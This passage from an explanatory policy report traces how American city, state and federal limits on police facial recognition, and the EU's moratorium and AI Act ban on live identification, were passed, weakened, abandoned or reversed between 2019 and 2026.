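| Who may sue | Anyone, after 30 days' notice | Unchanged | Only people affected, and only if the city has not corrected the violation within 30 days |

The change to who may sue probably mattered more than the rules on phones, because the ordinance had no penalty other than lawsuits. The ban is still in the San Francisco Administrative Code, although in 2024 voters gave the police more freedom to acquire other surveillance technology.

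### Somerville, Boston and Portland

In June 2019, Somerville, a city next to Boston, banned its departments from using facial recognition. Its council objected mainly to surveillance itself. In the ban's recitals, it compared widespread public face surveillance to requiring everyone to display a photo ID card at all times, and called the benefits "few and speculative" (Somerville City Council, 2019).

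Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban on 24 June 2020, enough to override a veto by the mayor, Marty Walsh (Connecticut Public, 2020). The ordinance's definition was broader than San Francisco's (Boston City Council, 2020). It included "capturing information about an individual" from the face, so it seems to cover software that guesses someone's age or mood. The ordinance also bound anyone acting on the city's behalf.

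Boston was more lenient about information from other agencies. *Report of Committee Chair* (Edwards, 2020) lists the ordinance's exemptions for evidence in investigations. Police could not run searches themselves but could still follow up tips from agencies that had used facial recognition, according to Built In's *Boston Police Can No Longer Use Facial Recognition Software*. Such tips were plausible, since a Massachusetts State Police lieutenant had told reporters in 2019, "It is technology we use."

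Portland, Oregon, unanimously passed two ordinances on 9 September 2020, one of which applied to city bureaus. The definition in the City of Portland's announcement of the vote matched San Francisco's almost word for word, but Portland's drafters dealt with phones in advance by exempting staff who verify themselves to unlock a device, according to Digital Watch's *Portland city (USA) introduces restrictions on facial recognition technology*. They also exempted software that detects faces so that the city can blur them before releasing a recording. A broad definition can work if the exemptions name the harmless uses, but the drafters have to think of them all.

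Portland's other ordinance banned private companies and individuals from using facial recognition in "places of public accommodation", which include shops, restaurants and hotels. It took effect on 1 January 2021 and was the first American ban on private use, according to Hunton, a law firm. Perkins Coie's *Time to Face the Country’s Strictest Facial Recognition Law* (2020) warned clients that a company that broke it could owe damages of up to $1,000 a day. Portland's businesses faced a heavier penalty than San Francisco's police did. JD Supra's *Portland’s New Facial Recognition Ban Increases Litigation Risk, Creates Uncertainty* states the business objection in its title.

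### Why the bans passed

The bans took little away from the police. San Francisco's department said it had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. Boston did not use the technology when its council voted, according to Boston City Council's *City Council votes to ban the use of face surveillance*. No detective could describe at a hearing a case that would have gone unsolved without the city's own use of the software.

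Campaigners were also already organised and had a model text. Six other local governments in northern California had already tightened their rules on surveillance technology, by Mehrotra's count. San Francisco modelled its oversight rules on a 2018 Berkeley law, which the council there had adopted unanimously, according to the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99 to Prohibit City* (2019). A coalition of 25 privacy, civil rights and justice groups wrote to San Francisco's officials to support the new ordinance. Campaigners could also cite the local case of Denise Green, whom six officers had forced to her knees at gunpoint after a licence-plate reader misidentified her car as stolen. San Francisco paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits.

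Boston's campaign looked similar. The local ACLU, the Muslim Justice League, the teachers' union and MIT researchers spoke in favor of the ban at a four-hour hearing, according to Privacy SOS's *Overwhelming Support For Banning Face Surveillance In Boston*.

Supporters' most quotable evidence came from studies of error rates. KQED reported that systems from Amazon, IBM and Microsoft made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the sponsors of Boston's ban called the technology racially discriminatory. But the studies mostly tested facial analysis, in which software guesses a person's sex from a photograph. San Francisco's definition of the banned technology does not cover that, though Boston's probably does. The studies did not measure how often police software picked out the wrong person, although software that is bad at facial analysis may well be bad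 at identifying people too.

The campaign for city bans began before the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020. San Francisco and Somerville had passed bans a year earlier, and Boston's council had sent its proposal to committee on 6 May. The protests may have helped to make the later votes unanimous.

The failure of a proposed moratorium in Washington State suggests that opposition mattered more than wording. Legislators in the state, which is home to Microsoft and Amazon, sought the moratorium in 2019, but it "was gutted following industry and police opposition", according to KQED. In San Francisco, the police asked for amendments, and Mehrotra judged local opposition to be minimal, although KQED described some hearings as heated.

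### The case against the bans

Opponents argued that police need help, especially in a city with many car break-ins and large public events. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-backed think tank, said facial recognition makes it cheaper and faster to find suspects and identify missing people. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, acknowledged legitimate worries about government surveillance but wanted safeguards on police use of the technology. He thought comparisons with China were silly, because the US constitution gives Americans protections from their government that Chinese citizens cannot rely on. Microsoft also opposed an outright ban but urged lawmakers to set limits.

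Joel Engardio, vice president of the residents' group Stop Crime SF, asked, "Rather than a blanket ban forever, why not a moratorium?" He wanted to leave room for the technology to improve. If the main problem is that the software misidentifies people, a permanent ban goes too far. The city could have let the police resume using facial recognition once a system's error rate was no higher than a set limit for every racial group.

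That would not have satisfied the people who drafted the ban, who thought greater accuracy made the problem worse. Cagle said that even perfectly accurate facial recognition would threaten civil rights, because the city could track who went to a protest. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, worried that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". Heyns had raised a similar objection to autonomous weapons.

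The safeguards Castro preferred had a practical weakness, because a city that wanted them in 2019 would have had to write most of them itself. The US Department of Justice said in a 2017 report, which Mehrotra quotes, that "the lack of rules and protocols" raised concerns that police would use facial recognition to monitor the public. Safeguards might have addressed those concerns, and Peskin's law included them for other surveillance technology. This suggests that the board accepted Castro's approach in general but made an exception for facial recognition.

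### How many cities

Castro said before the vote that he would "be surprised if it finds success in a lot of other cities". By May 2022 American cities and counties had 17 partial or total bans on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*, which suggested that the number might already have peaked. New Orleans was by then debating whether to repeal the ban it had adopted in December 2020.

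The figure seems to rest on a list of laws kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports the bans. Each law counts once, whether it restricts some police searches or forbids them all, and whether it applies to a small town or to Boston. The figure covers only use by local government, so Portland's ban on use by private companies does not add to it. Counts can differ even within one state. Boston's ordinance named four other Massachusetts municipalities with bans, while the ACLU of Massachusetts counted five in the same month. Built In's list suggests that the ordinance omitted Northampton.

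## Facial recognition limits in American states and Congress, and their reversal

A state law can bind sheriffs and state police, whom no city council controls. It also has to get past statewide police associations and a governor who can veto it. California, Massachusetts and Virginia each passed limits on police use of facial recognition between 2019 and 2021. By 2023, the strictest version of each had expired or been replaced by a weaker one.

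### California's body-camera ban

Phil Ting, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced AB 1215 in the California Assembly in February 2019. The original bill, in the California Legislature's *Law enforcement* (2019), mostly changed "should" to "shall" in guidelines on how long police keep body-camera recordings, and had nothing to do with facial recognition. By the time the Assembly passed it in May, by 45 votes to 17, it had become a permanent ban on using facial recognition with those cameras.

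Two definitions made the state ban broader than it sounded. It covered any camera that an officer wore or carried, including phones and tablets, and it defined "use" to include asking another agency or a company to run a search. San Francisco's ban became unclear on the second point after it was amended in December 2019. The state ban did not cover fixed cameras, so a detective could still search for a face from a shop's security video. According to the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB1034* (2024), the sponsors of a later bill credited the state ban with ending a mobile facial recognition programme in the San Diego area that had not produced one arrest or prosecution in seven years.

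According to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), a group that campaigns against federal surveillance, the state Senate then amended the bill twice, first to repeal the ban automatically in 2027 and then to move the date up to 1 January 2023. The bill passed the Senate by 22 votes to 15, one more than the 21 it needed. *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022), an editorial in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, blames the time limit on pressure from police agencies. The editorial supported the ban, but the one-vote margin makes its explanation plausible.

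Lou Turriaga, a director of the Los Angeles police union, argued that facial recognition could help officers recognise felons or abducted children, and asked why the state would take it away. But no police agency in California was using it with body cameras, according to press reports cited by the Tenth Amendment Center. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which had also opposed San Francisco's ban, argued in *Banning Facial Recognition in Police Body Cameras Will Make Californians Less Safe* (2019) that the bill rested on fallacies about the technology. But Axon, a leading maker of body cameras, had announced in June 2019 that it would not add facial recognition for the foreseeable future, according to the ACLU of Southern California.

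Steven Bradford, a Democratic state senator, tried to make California's ban permanent in 2022. His bill, SB 1038, received 19 votes in favour and nine against on 26 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Law enforcement* (2022). It failed because it needed 21 votes, a majority of all 40 seats, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. The Senate agreed to reconsider the bill but shelved it the next day.

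The sunset clause decided the outcome because it meant the ban's supporters needed 21 votes to keep it in force. If the original ban had been permanent, the nine opponents would have needed another 12 senators to repeal it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Law enforcement* (2023) reports that Senate staff had neither found nor received evidence that the ban significantly hampered the police. This is fairly weak evidence in the ban's favour, since hardly any forces had used the technology with body cameras beforehand and few could therefore say what they had lost. The committee had better evidence on accuracy, quoting a 2020 Purdue University dissertation that found error rates as high as 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving.

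In 2023 Lori Wilson, an Assembly Democrat, proposed a new ten-year ban, AB 1034. The committee cut it to three years so that lawmakers could review improvements in the technology. More than 50 civil rights and social justice groups supported the bill, and more than 20 law enforcement organisations opposed it. The Assembly passed it with 41 votes, the minimum, but in September the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Senator Steve Glazer's request, according to LegiScan's *Law enforcement* (2023). In August 2024 lawmakers replaced the bill's entire text with an exemption from labour law in the construction industry.

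Efforts to regulate the technology rather than ban it also failed. In 2023 Ting himself proposed letting police use it, including on body-camera images, as long as a match was not the only basis for an arrest. Another bill, AB 1814, died in August 2024. *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder and Cagle, 2024) counted it as the third such bill California had rejected in five years. Civil liberties groups opposed these bills because they thought the safeguards would mainly give the practice legal approval. But the ban had expired, so the bills' failure left police free to use the technology.

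AB 1215 counts as weakened because it was made temporary before adoption, and both attempts to renew it count as abandoned. Axon has since changed its position too. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with software that checks faces against a watch list.

### Massachusetts and the governor's veto

Massachusetts lawmakers began considering a moratorium in 2019, with a bill that would have stopped all government use of facial recognition until a statute expressly authorised it (Massachusetts Legislature, 2019). In July 2020, after George Floyd's murder, the state Senate voted 30 to 7 for a police reform bill that included a shorter moratorium. The moratorium would have lasted until at least the end of 2021, when a study committee was to recommend either regulation or a permanent ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Massachusetts Edges Toward First State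 Facial Recognition Ban* (2020).

Negotiators from the two chambers replaced that with a stricter rule in Section 26 of the version lawmakers passed on 1 December. It had no end date, and it barred every public agency in Massachusetts from acquiring, possessing or using facial recognition, or asking anyone else for its results. The main exception let police ask the Registry of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences, to search its photographs if they had a warrant in a violent felony case, or without a warrant if somebody was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

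Charlie Baker, the Republican governor, sent the bill back to lawmakers on 10 December. Baker (2020) objected to several parts of it and asked them to delete Section 26 and study facial recognition instead. He wrote that the technology had helped imprison a child rapist and an accomplice to a double murder. He did not intend to sign the bill unless lawmakers addressed his concerns.

Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts replied that Section 26 was not a ban and would have allowed searches in those cases. Crockford was right about the text. The Project On Government Oversight (2020), a watchdog group, had told Baker a week earlier that the limits would "in no way hamper" serious investigations. Baker could have made a better case by citing lesser crimes, because Section 26 would have barred police from using facial recognition to search for a burglar or a fraudster, even with a clear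 photograph and a judge's approval.

Baker's bargaining position was stronger than his examples. The House had passed the bill by 92 votes to 67, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Baker signs police reform bill into law*. Lawmakers agreed to a compromise on 21 December, and Baker signed it ten days later. Will Brownsberger, the senator who negotiated the bill, listed the changes for his constituents in *Governor’s amendment to police reform, as adopted*. One entry begins "Reverses permanent ban on facial recognition."

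| Part of the rule | As first passed | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | All state and local agencies | Police |
| Crimes | Violent felonies | Any crime |
| What police must show a judge | Probable cause that the search will lead to evidence | Reasonable grounds to think the result "relevant and material" |
| Emergencies | Immediate danger of death or serious injury | "Substantial risk of harm" |
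| Who runs the search | The Registry of Motor Vehicles | The registry, the State Police or the FBI |
| Notice to people identified in an emergency search | Within 72 hours, unless a judge allows a delay or issues a warrant | None required |
| Results obtained illegally | Courts may not admit them | No rule |

One of the largest changes was to the law's scope. The first version prohibited the technology in general and then listed exceptions, while the final one regulates only a "facial recognition search", which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 220* defines as comparing an unknown person's face with pictures of known people. An officer apparently needs no court order to use the technology to follow a known suspect through hours of street video, because the officer is not trying to identify an unknown person. The statute still defines software that recognises people by their voice or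 the way they walk, but lawmakers deleted the sentence that made using it illegal.

The looser rule did not lead to many searches at first. State police received eight written requests in the year to September 2022, seven with a court order and one in an emergency, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. The low number may mean that even a weak requirement for an order discourages casual use, or that some searches went unreported.

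The final law also created a commission to study facial recognition, and the commission recommended returning to a warrant based on probable cause. The ACLU of Massachusetts called the current standard "an extremely low threshold" in testimony supporting a bill to carry out the recommendations. A newer version of the bill cleared the judiciary committee in September 2025 but was still in the Senate's budget committee on 24 November 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025). This report classes the 2020 limit as weakened.

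### Virginia's one-year prohibition

Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic delegate, drafted Virginia's bill after *The Virginian-Pilot* revealed that gang detectives in Norfolk had been using facial recognition, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Virginia Lawmakers Ban Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2021). The House of Delegates first passed a version that would have let a city or county authorise its police to use the technology by ordinance. The Senate amended the bill heavily, as the Tenth Amendment Center (2021) reported, and the final act required a state law instead. This made the bill stricter, and the Virginia Sheriffs' Association complained about the loss of the local option, according to Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology*.

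Virginia's act took effect on 1 July 2021. Local and campus police could not "purchase or deploy" facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it, and any force already using it had to stop. The Virginia General Assembly defined the technology as a system that matches facial data "to identify individuals in photos, videos, or real time", so the ban covered searches of recordings as well as live cameras. Government Technology reported that the ban did not apply to state police or airport police. Delegates approved the governor's amendment to the bill by 99 votes to 1.

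The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia HB2031* also set conditions for lifting the prohibition. Any law authorising campus police to use the technology would have to keep the system under the department's exclusive control and require a warrant for access to its data. But a later legislature could pass a law without those protections, because one legislature cannot bind the next.

Senator Scott Surovell, also a Democrat, sponsored the replacement in 2022. A committee draft from the Virginia General Assembly (2022) changed the 2021 sentence that began "No local law-enforcement agency shall purchase or deploy facial recognition technology" to "A local law-enforcement agency may use facial recognition technology for authorized uses." Another draft would have allowed police to use the technology only to investigate a specific crime or a specific concern for someone's welfare.

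The law that passed authorises 14 uses of facial recognition. Police may try to identify anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime, as well as victims, witnesses, missing people, the dead and people they have lawfully detained. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) says the list matches what American investigators already did with the technology. That seems fair, since the list leaves out little that a detective would want to do with a photograph.

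The law still bars police from using the software to track people in public in real time, and from citing a match in an affidavit as probable cause for a warrant. Cliff Hayes, a Democratic delegate who spoke for the bill, said he did not take the subject lightly, as a Black man who had been profiled in many situations, but he thought the technology would help.

Software must also score at least 98% "true positives" in an accuracy test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. One critic of San Francisco's ban had likewise wanted to leave room for better software.

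However, a true-positive rate measures only one kind of error. Suppose police submit photographs of 100 people, 50 of whom are in the database. Software with a rate of 98% would find 49 of those 50, but the rate does not measure how often it would match the other 50 to a stranger, who could then be wrongfully arrested. The draft also allowed a score from "one or more datasets relevant to the application", so a company might qualify by using an easy one. Clare Garvie, an expert on police use of the technology whom the California committee cites, points out that NIST tests use clear pictures, while police often search with blurry or distant ones.

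Virginia's prohibition is classified here as reversed, after exactly one year, though this is debatable. The Tenth Amendment Center called it a moratorium because it was to last until a statute allowed the technology, and in 2022 a statute did. On that view, the prohibition ended as drafted. But legislators can end any ban by passing a statute, so the condition added nothing to their ordinary power of repeal.

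### New Orleans

New Orleans also reversed its ban, after 19 months. In December 2020 its city council banned facial recognition, along with software that predicts crime and devices that imitate mobile phone masts. The police had admitted the month before, after years of denials, that they obtained facial recognition searches through other agencies.

Killings had risen by then, from about 120 in 2019 to about 200 in 2020, and they rose again in 2021. Reuters reported in May 2022 that the city had 67% more homicides in the previous two years than in the two years before that. Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked for the ban to end, and Ferguson argued that police needed the technology to solve these crimes.

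On 21 July 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 for a new ordinance that let police use facial recognition to identify a suspect in a violent crime, but not for general surveillance. Detectives had to send each request to a state intelligence centre, where trained examiners would run the search. The ban therefore counts as reversed, although part of it survived.

Police used their new power rarely and without much success. *Politico* obtained records for roughly the first ten months and reported in October 2023 that the centre had completed 15 searches. Nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. The searches had led to one arrest.

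Meanwhile, officers were getting far more help from a private network. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Project NOLA, a local non-profit, had been running live facial recognition on more than 200 cameras. Since early 2023 its software had compared passers-by with a watch list and sent alerts to officers' phones. The newspaper linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests, some for non-violent offences.

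The city did not own the cameras or run the software, but officers who acted on the alerts bypassed the examiners and the restriction to violent crime. Anne Kirkpatrick, the new superintendent, had paused the alerts in April while the department checked whether they were legal. In mid-2025 the council considered a proposal that would have legalised live facial recognition, instead of restoring the ban. Project NOLA's supporters argued that the alerts took dangerous people off the streets. Civil liberties critics objected that a private organisation chose whom to put on the list and that the public had no say.

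### Searches by other agencies

Police in other cities with bans also turned to outside agencies. The California committee, relying on a 2020 report in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, said San Francisco officers "may have skirted" the ban by getting another agency to run a search in a gun case. In 2024 *The Washington Post* counted at least five searches that San Francisco police had requested from outside agencies since the ban. In Austin, Texas, which had restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received at least 13 searches from a neighbouring police force.

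Better wording could have dealt with some of this. California's body-camera ban and the first Massachusetts text both prohibited asking a third party for a search, and the Massachusetts text would also have kept the results out of court. But such clauses are hard to enforce, because one detective can email a photograph to another and nobody outside the two departments will know unless a reporter or defence lawyer asks for the records. Even a well-drafted city ban depends partly on what neighbouring forces are allowed to do.

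The numbers are small compared with unrestricted use. Los Angeles police used facial recognition nearly 30,000 times between 2009 and 2020, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that the committee cites. The bans in San Francisco and Austin probably prevented most searches, but not all.

### Whether crime forced the reversals

The timing only partly supports officials in New Orleans, who said that crime had changed their minds. Murders across the United States rose by almost 30% in 2020, and Virginia and New Orleans reversed their limits in 2022. But Boston, Portland, New Orleans and Virginia had all passed those limits during or after that rise. The Massachusetts governor cited two solved crimes rather than an increase in unsolved ones, and California added its sunset clause in 2019, before the rise.

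Elections may explain more in New Orleans. Five of the council's seven members were new in 2022, including Eugene Green, who sponsored the reversal. Jason Williams, who had sponsored the ban, had left to become district attorney. Crime was probably one reason voters chose different people, so the two explanations overlap. In Virginia, Republicans had won the governorship and the House of Delegates in November 2021, but Democrats also sponsored and defended the law that ended the prohibition.

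Police groups were already arguing against limits on facial recognition before crime rose, and rising crime strengthened their argument. They fought the California bills in 2019, when crime was low, and again in 2022 and 2023. Symon (2019), in *RECAP*, and the California committee both record their opposition. Virginia's sheriffs objected as soon as the legislature passed the prohibition. The main police union in Massachusetts opposed much of the reform bill, according to GBH's *Baker Signs Landmark Massachusetts Policing Reform Law* (2020).

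*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the police argument that facial recognition reduces crime. It compared 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, using the different dates at which police forces adopted the technology. Adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence, including homicide. This finding deserves some weight, but forces that bought the software early may have had more money or better detectives, and the study ends before any city had reversed a ban. It also cannot explain the later fall in killings in New Orleans, where 15 searches could hardly have affected the total.

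Opponents of police use of facial recognition rely mostly on individual cases. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and two small children after the software wrongly matched him to a theft, as Crockford told GBH. Such cases show that wrongful matches can cause serious harm but not how often they do, and the study of crime rates does not measure that either. A legislator could believe both the cases and the study and still have to decide how many wrongful arrests to accept in exchange for a fall in violence.

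### The companies' pauses

Three technology companies stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to police within days of each other in June 2020. IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition, but in 2023 *The Verge* reported that it had signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics system that included face matching. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software to give Congress time to pass rules, and extended it indefinitely in 2021. The moratorium proved narrow, since the US Justice Department disclosed in 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, and Amazon said the project did not break its promise. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until the country had a national law based on human rights. It has kept that pause, and in 2024 also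 barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Throughout, police could buy from other companies, including Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs from social media and other websites.

### The federal moratorium bill

Congress never passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for. In June 2020, Democratic senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley, with Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley, introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from acquiring or using facial recognition, or using information that others had obtained with it. It would also have barred courts from admitting evidence from illegal searches and let people sue if an agency violated their rights. States and cities would have lost some federal policing grants unless they adopted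 similar moratoria, which could have extended the halt to most of the country's police.

The moratorium would have ended only when Congress passed a law expressly authorising the technology. That law would have had to name the permitted agencies and uses, set standards for accuracy across race and sex, and protect due process. These requirements were much more detailed than Virginia's, but they would not have bound later lawmakers any more firmly.

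The sponsors introduced the bill again in 2021 and 2023, but it died in committee all three times and counts as abandoned. Democrats controlled both chambers in 2021 and 2022, so Republican opposition cannot be the whole explanation. Drafting problems cannot fully explain the failures either, since no committee voted on the text or bargained over its exemptions, and the sponsors kept its central provisions from one Congress to the next.

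Immigration enforcement revived the issue in 2025. In June, *404 Media* revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by pointing a camera at their faces. Supporters say the app lets officers quickly confirm whether someone is in the country legally. Critics fear that officers will trust a false match over a person's own documents, and object that people on the street cannot refuse a scan.

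In February 2026 Markey, Merkley and Jayapal introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using facial recognition and similar technology. The 2020 bill covered the whole federal government. Republicans controlled both chambers, and neither passed the 2026 bill.

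## The European Union's facial recognition moratorium

In December 2019 officials at the European Commission drafted a moratorium broader than any American ban. It would have barred both companies and public bodies from using facial recognition in public spaces across the EU for three to five years. The Commission dropped the idea within weeks. In 2024 the EU adopted a permanent ban, but it covers only live identification by police.

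### The leaked draft

The moratorium appeared in a draft white paper on AI, a document the European Commission uses to try out ideas for future laws. It would have barred companies and public bodies from using facial recognition in public spaces "for a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)", according to Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*. Officials would have spent the time developing "a sound methodology for assessing the impacts of this technology" and ways to manage its risks. The moratorium would have ended after the fixed period even if they had not finished.

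Reuters reported that the draft allowed exceptions for security projects and for research and development. If "security" had included ordinary policing, the moratorium would have stopped supermarkets from using facial recognition to identify shoplifters while still letting police use it to search for them. Without a broad exception, it could have disrupted large plans in Germany and France. Germany wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and France was preparing a legal framework for adding it to video surveillance.

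The officials who wrote the draft had already advised against the moratorium. Drozdiak (2020) reported in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition* that they listed five ways to regulate AI and recommended three, none of which included the moratorium. They called a ban "a far-reaching measure" and worried that it could slow the technology's "development and uptake". They thought it "preferable to focus at this stage on full implementation" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, according to Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*.

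In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority used the GDPR to fine a municipality €20,000 for recording pupils' attendance with facial recognition. But the GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations, which have their own directive, so enforcing it more fully would have done little to limit police surveillance.

### Five weeks from leak to white paper

Journalists reported on the draft in mid-January 2020. A revised version dated 21 January no longer mentioned a moratorium, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. It instead proposed guidelines and accuracy criteria, and included a new statement that the rules for AI should not be "overly prescriptive".

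Another draft of the white paper circulated in the week before publication. It let each member state decide how and when to permit facial recognition in public, and recommended that independent bodies assess every proposed use, according to The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*. The Commission published the white paper on 19 February without a moratorium. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, promised "a broad European debate" on which circumstances, "if any", might justify the technology, according to Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*.

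Only a few of the reasons for the change are on record. Apart from the officials' doubts in the first draft, the best evidence comes from two anonymous insiders quoted by The Irish Times. One said the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the moratorium. The other said the "security community" opposed it because "they think it's a good tool".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared a ban to using a cleaver where a scalpel would do, while Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, voiced support for one, according to Gadgets 360 (2020). The US government urged Europe to avoid aggressive regulation of AI in general.

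Other explanations are inferences. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) wrote that the Commission had dropped the ban after stakeholders raised concerns about the leaked draft. The order of events is right, but the moratorium was gone only four days after Drozdiak's report, and officials had recommended against it before anyone outside had seen it. Lobbying after the leak probably confirmed a decision the Commission was already likely to make. Germany and France's plans gave them an obvious motive to object, but are not evidence that they did.

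Stephanie Hare, a researcher and campaigner, said the Commission had "got cold feet" and was risking civil liberties in the name of profit. The officials' worry about "uptake" partly supports her charge. Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, protested that the EU had to prevent mass surveillance before it understood the effects on people's rights. This is close to the draft's argument for a pause.

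The moratorium counts as abandoned. Its wording was loose, but nobody seems to have tried to improve it.

### A permanent ban on live identification by police

The idea returned in April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 would have banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Remote biometric identification is the EU's term for identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. Unlike the ban in the leaked draft, this one was permanent, but it was narrower, leaving out private companies and searches of recorded video.

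The Commission argued that live identification was especially intrusive because it takes effect at once and leaves little chance to check a match. Officers may stop an innocent passer-by seconds after the software makes a mistake, whereas a detective with a recording has time to look again. But recordings let police trace a person's movements over the past several weeks, which live cameras cannot do.

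The proposal had exceptions from the start. Police could use facial recognition to search for victims of crime and missing children, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in 32 categories of crime if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. They needed prior authorisation and a national law allowing the use. Slides published by the Council of the EU list three "absolute" prohibitions and list the one on facial recognition separately. They describe all the prohibitions together as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation".

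On 6 October 2021, the European Parliament voted 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on biometric processing by police that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. The resolution also called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, except to identify victims of crime. Its conditions for ending the moratorium included technical standards that fully respected fundamental rights and evidence that the technology was necessary. These conditions were more demanding than a fixed end date, but the resolution did not say who would decide when they had been met.

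Governments moved in the opposite direction. In December 2022 the Council, which represents them, adopted a position that let police use live identification to investigate any offence carrying a sentence of at least five years, and to protect critical infrastructure and people's health. The position also excluded border control areas from the definition of a publicly accessible space, according to CDT, a digital rights group. This removed border areas from the ban without adding an exception to it.

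Parliament adopted its own text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The text banned live identification in publicly accessible spaces outright, and allowed searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*). The vote was on the whole Act, however, and members had first rejected amendments from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) that would have allowed exceptions to the live ban, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The margin therefore overstates support for the ban itself.

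In the debate the day before the vote, one speaker complained that other groups refused to use AI "to protect children, catch criminals and protect us from terrorism", according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’*. The argument is serious because cameras at a station might find a kidnapped child before the kidnapper boards a train, and Parliament's text would have made that search illegal.

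Amnesty International (2023) argued that no use of remote biometric identification respects human rights, and that no technical fix would change this. The software has to scan every passenger's face to find one kidnapped child. Exceptions for cases like kidnapping limit when police may use the system, but they also give police a reason to install it, and once the cameras are in place, a city can use them at a protest.

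### Which governments wanted exemptions

Minutes and other internal papers identify many of the governments that wanted to narrow the ban. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) analyses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors.

France led the effort to exempt national security from the Act. On 18 November 2022 its representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted the exemption to cover every authority acting for national security, including the police, not just the armed forces. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported it.

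A year later the argument was over which crimes would justify live facial recognition. In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary asked for a longer list. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones, and the final Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, exclude both from "publicly accessible space". France also wanted police to be able to search for people with links to violent extremism or terrorism by a religious or political badge.

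Minutes of private meetings are good evidence of what governments wanted, because the ambassadors had no public audience to impress. They are weaker evidence of who caused the result, because the Commission had already included exceptions for victims, terrorism and criminal suspects in 2021, and governments were defending and widening them.

A week before the last round of talks opened on 6 December, Amnesty International (2023) warned that the Council risked "severely under-regulating" AI in policing. Spain, which was negotiating for the member governments, wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators did not reach the prohibitions until six in the morning, after a night without a break.

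The text the Council presented during these talks listed 19 types of crime and treated searches of recordings as a "high-risk" use, which is legal but subject to conditions. According to Henning's *The Member States’ Wish List*, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache, supported the Council's demands at least temporarily, while the other, Brando Benifei, opposed them.

### Parliament's text and the final Article 5

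The negotiators announced a deal on 8 December 2023. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* called it a departure from Parliament's full ban.

| Part of the ban | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Illegal in every publicly accessible space | Illegal, with exceptions |
| Recorded video | Illegal, unless a judge first approves a search linked to a listed serious crime | Outside the ban. A separate article sets conditions for police |
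| Who must obey | Police, other public bodies and companies | Police and anyone acting for law enforcement |
| Exceptions for live use | None | Missing people and certain victims; threats to life and terrorist attacks; suspects in 16 types of crime |
| Prior authorisation | Irrelevant, since no live use was legal | From a court or an independent authority, or within 24 hours in an emergency |
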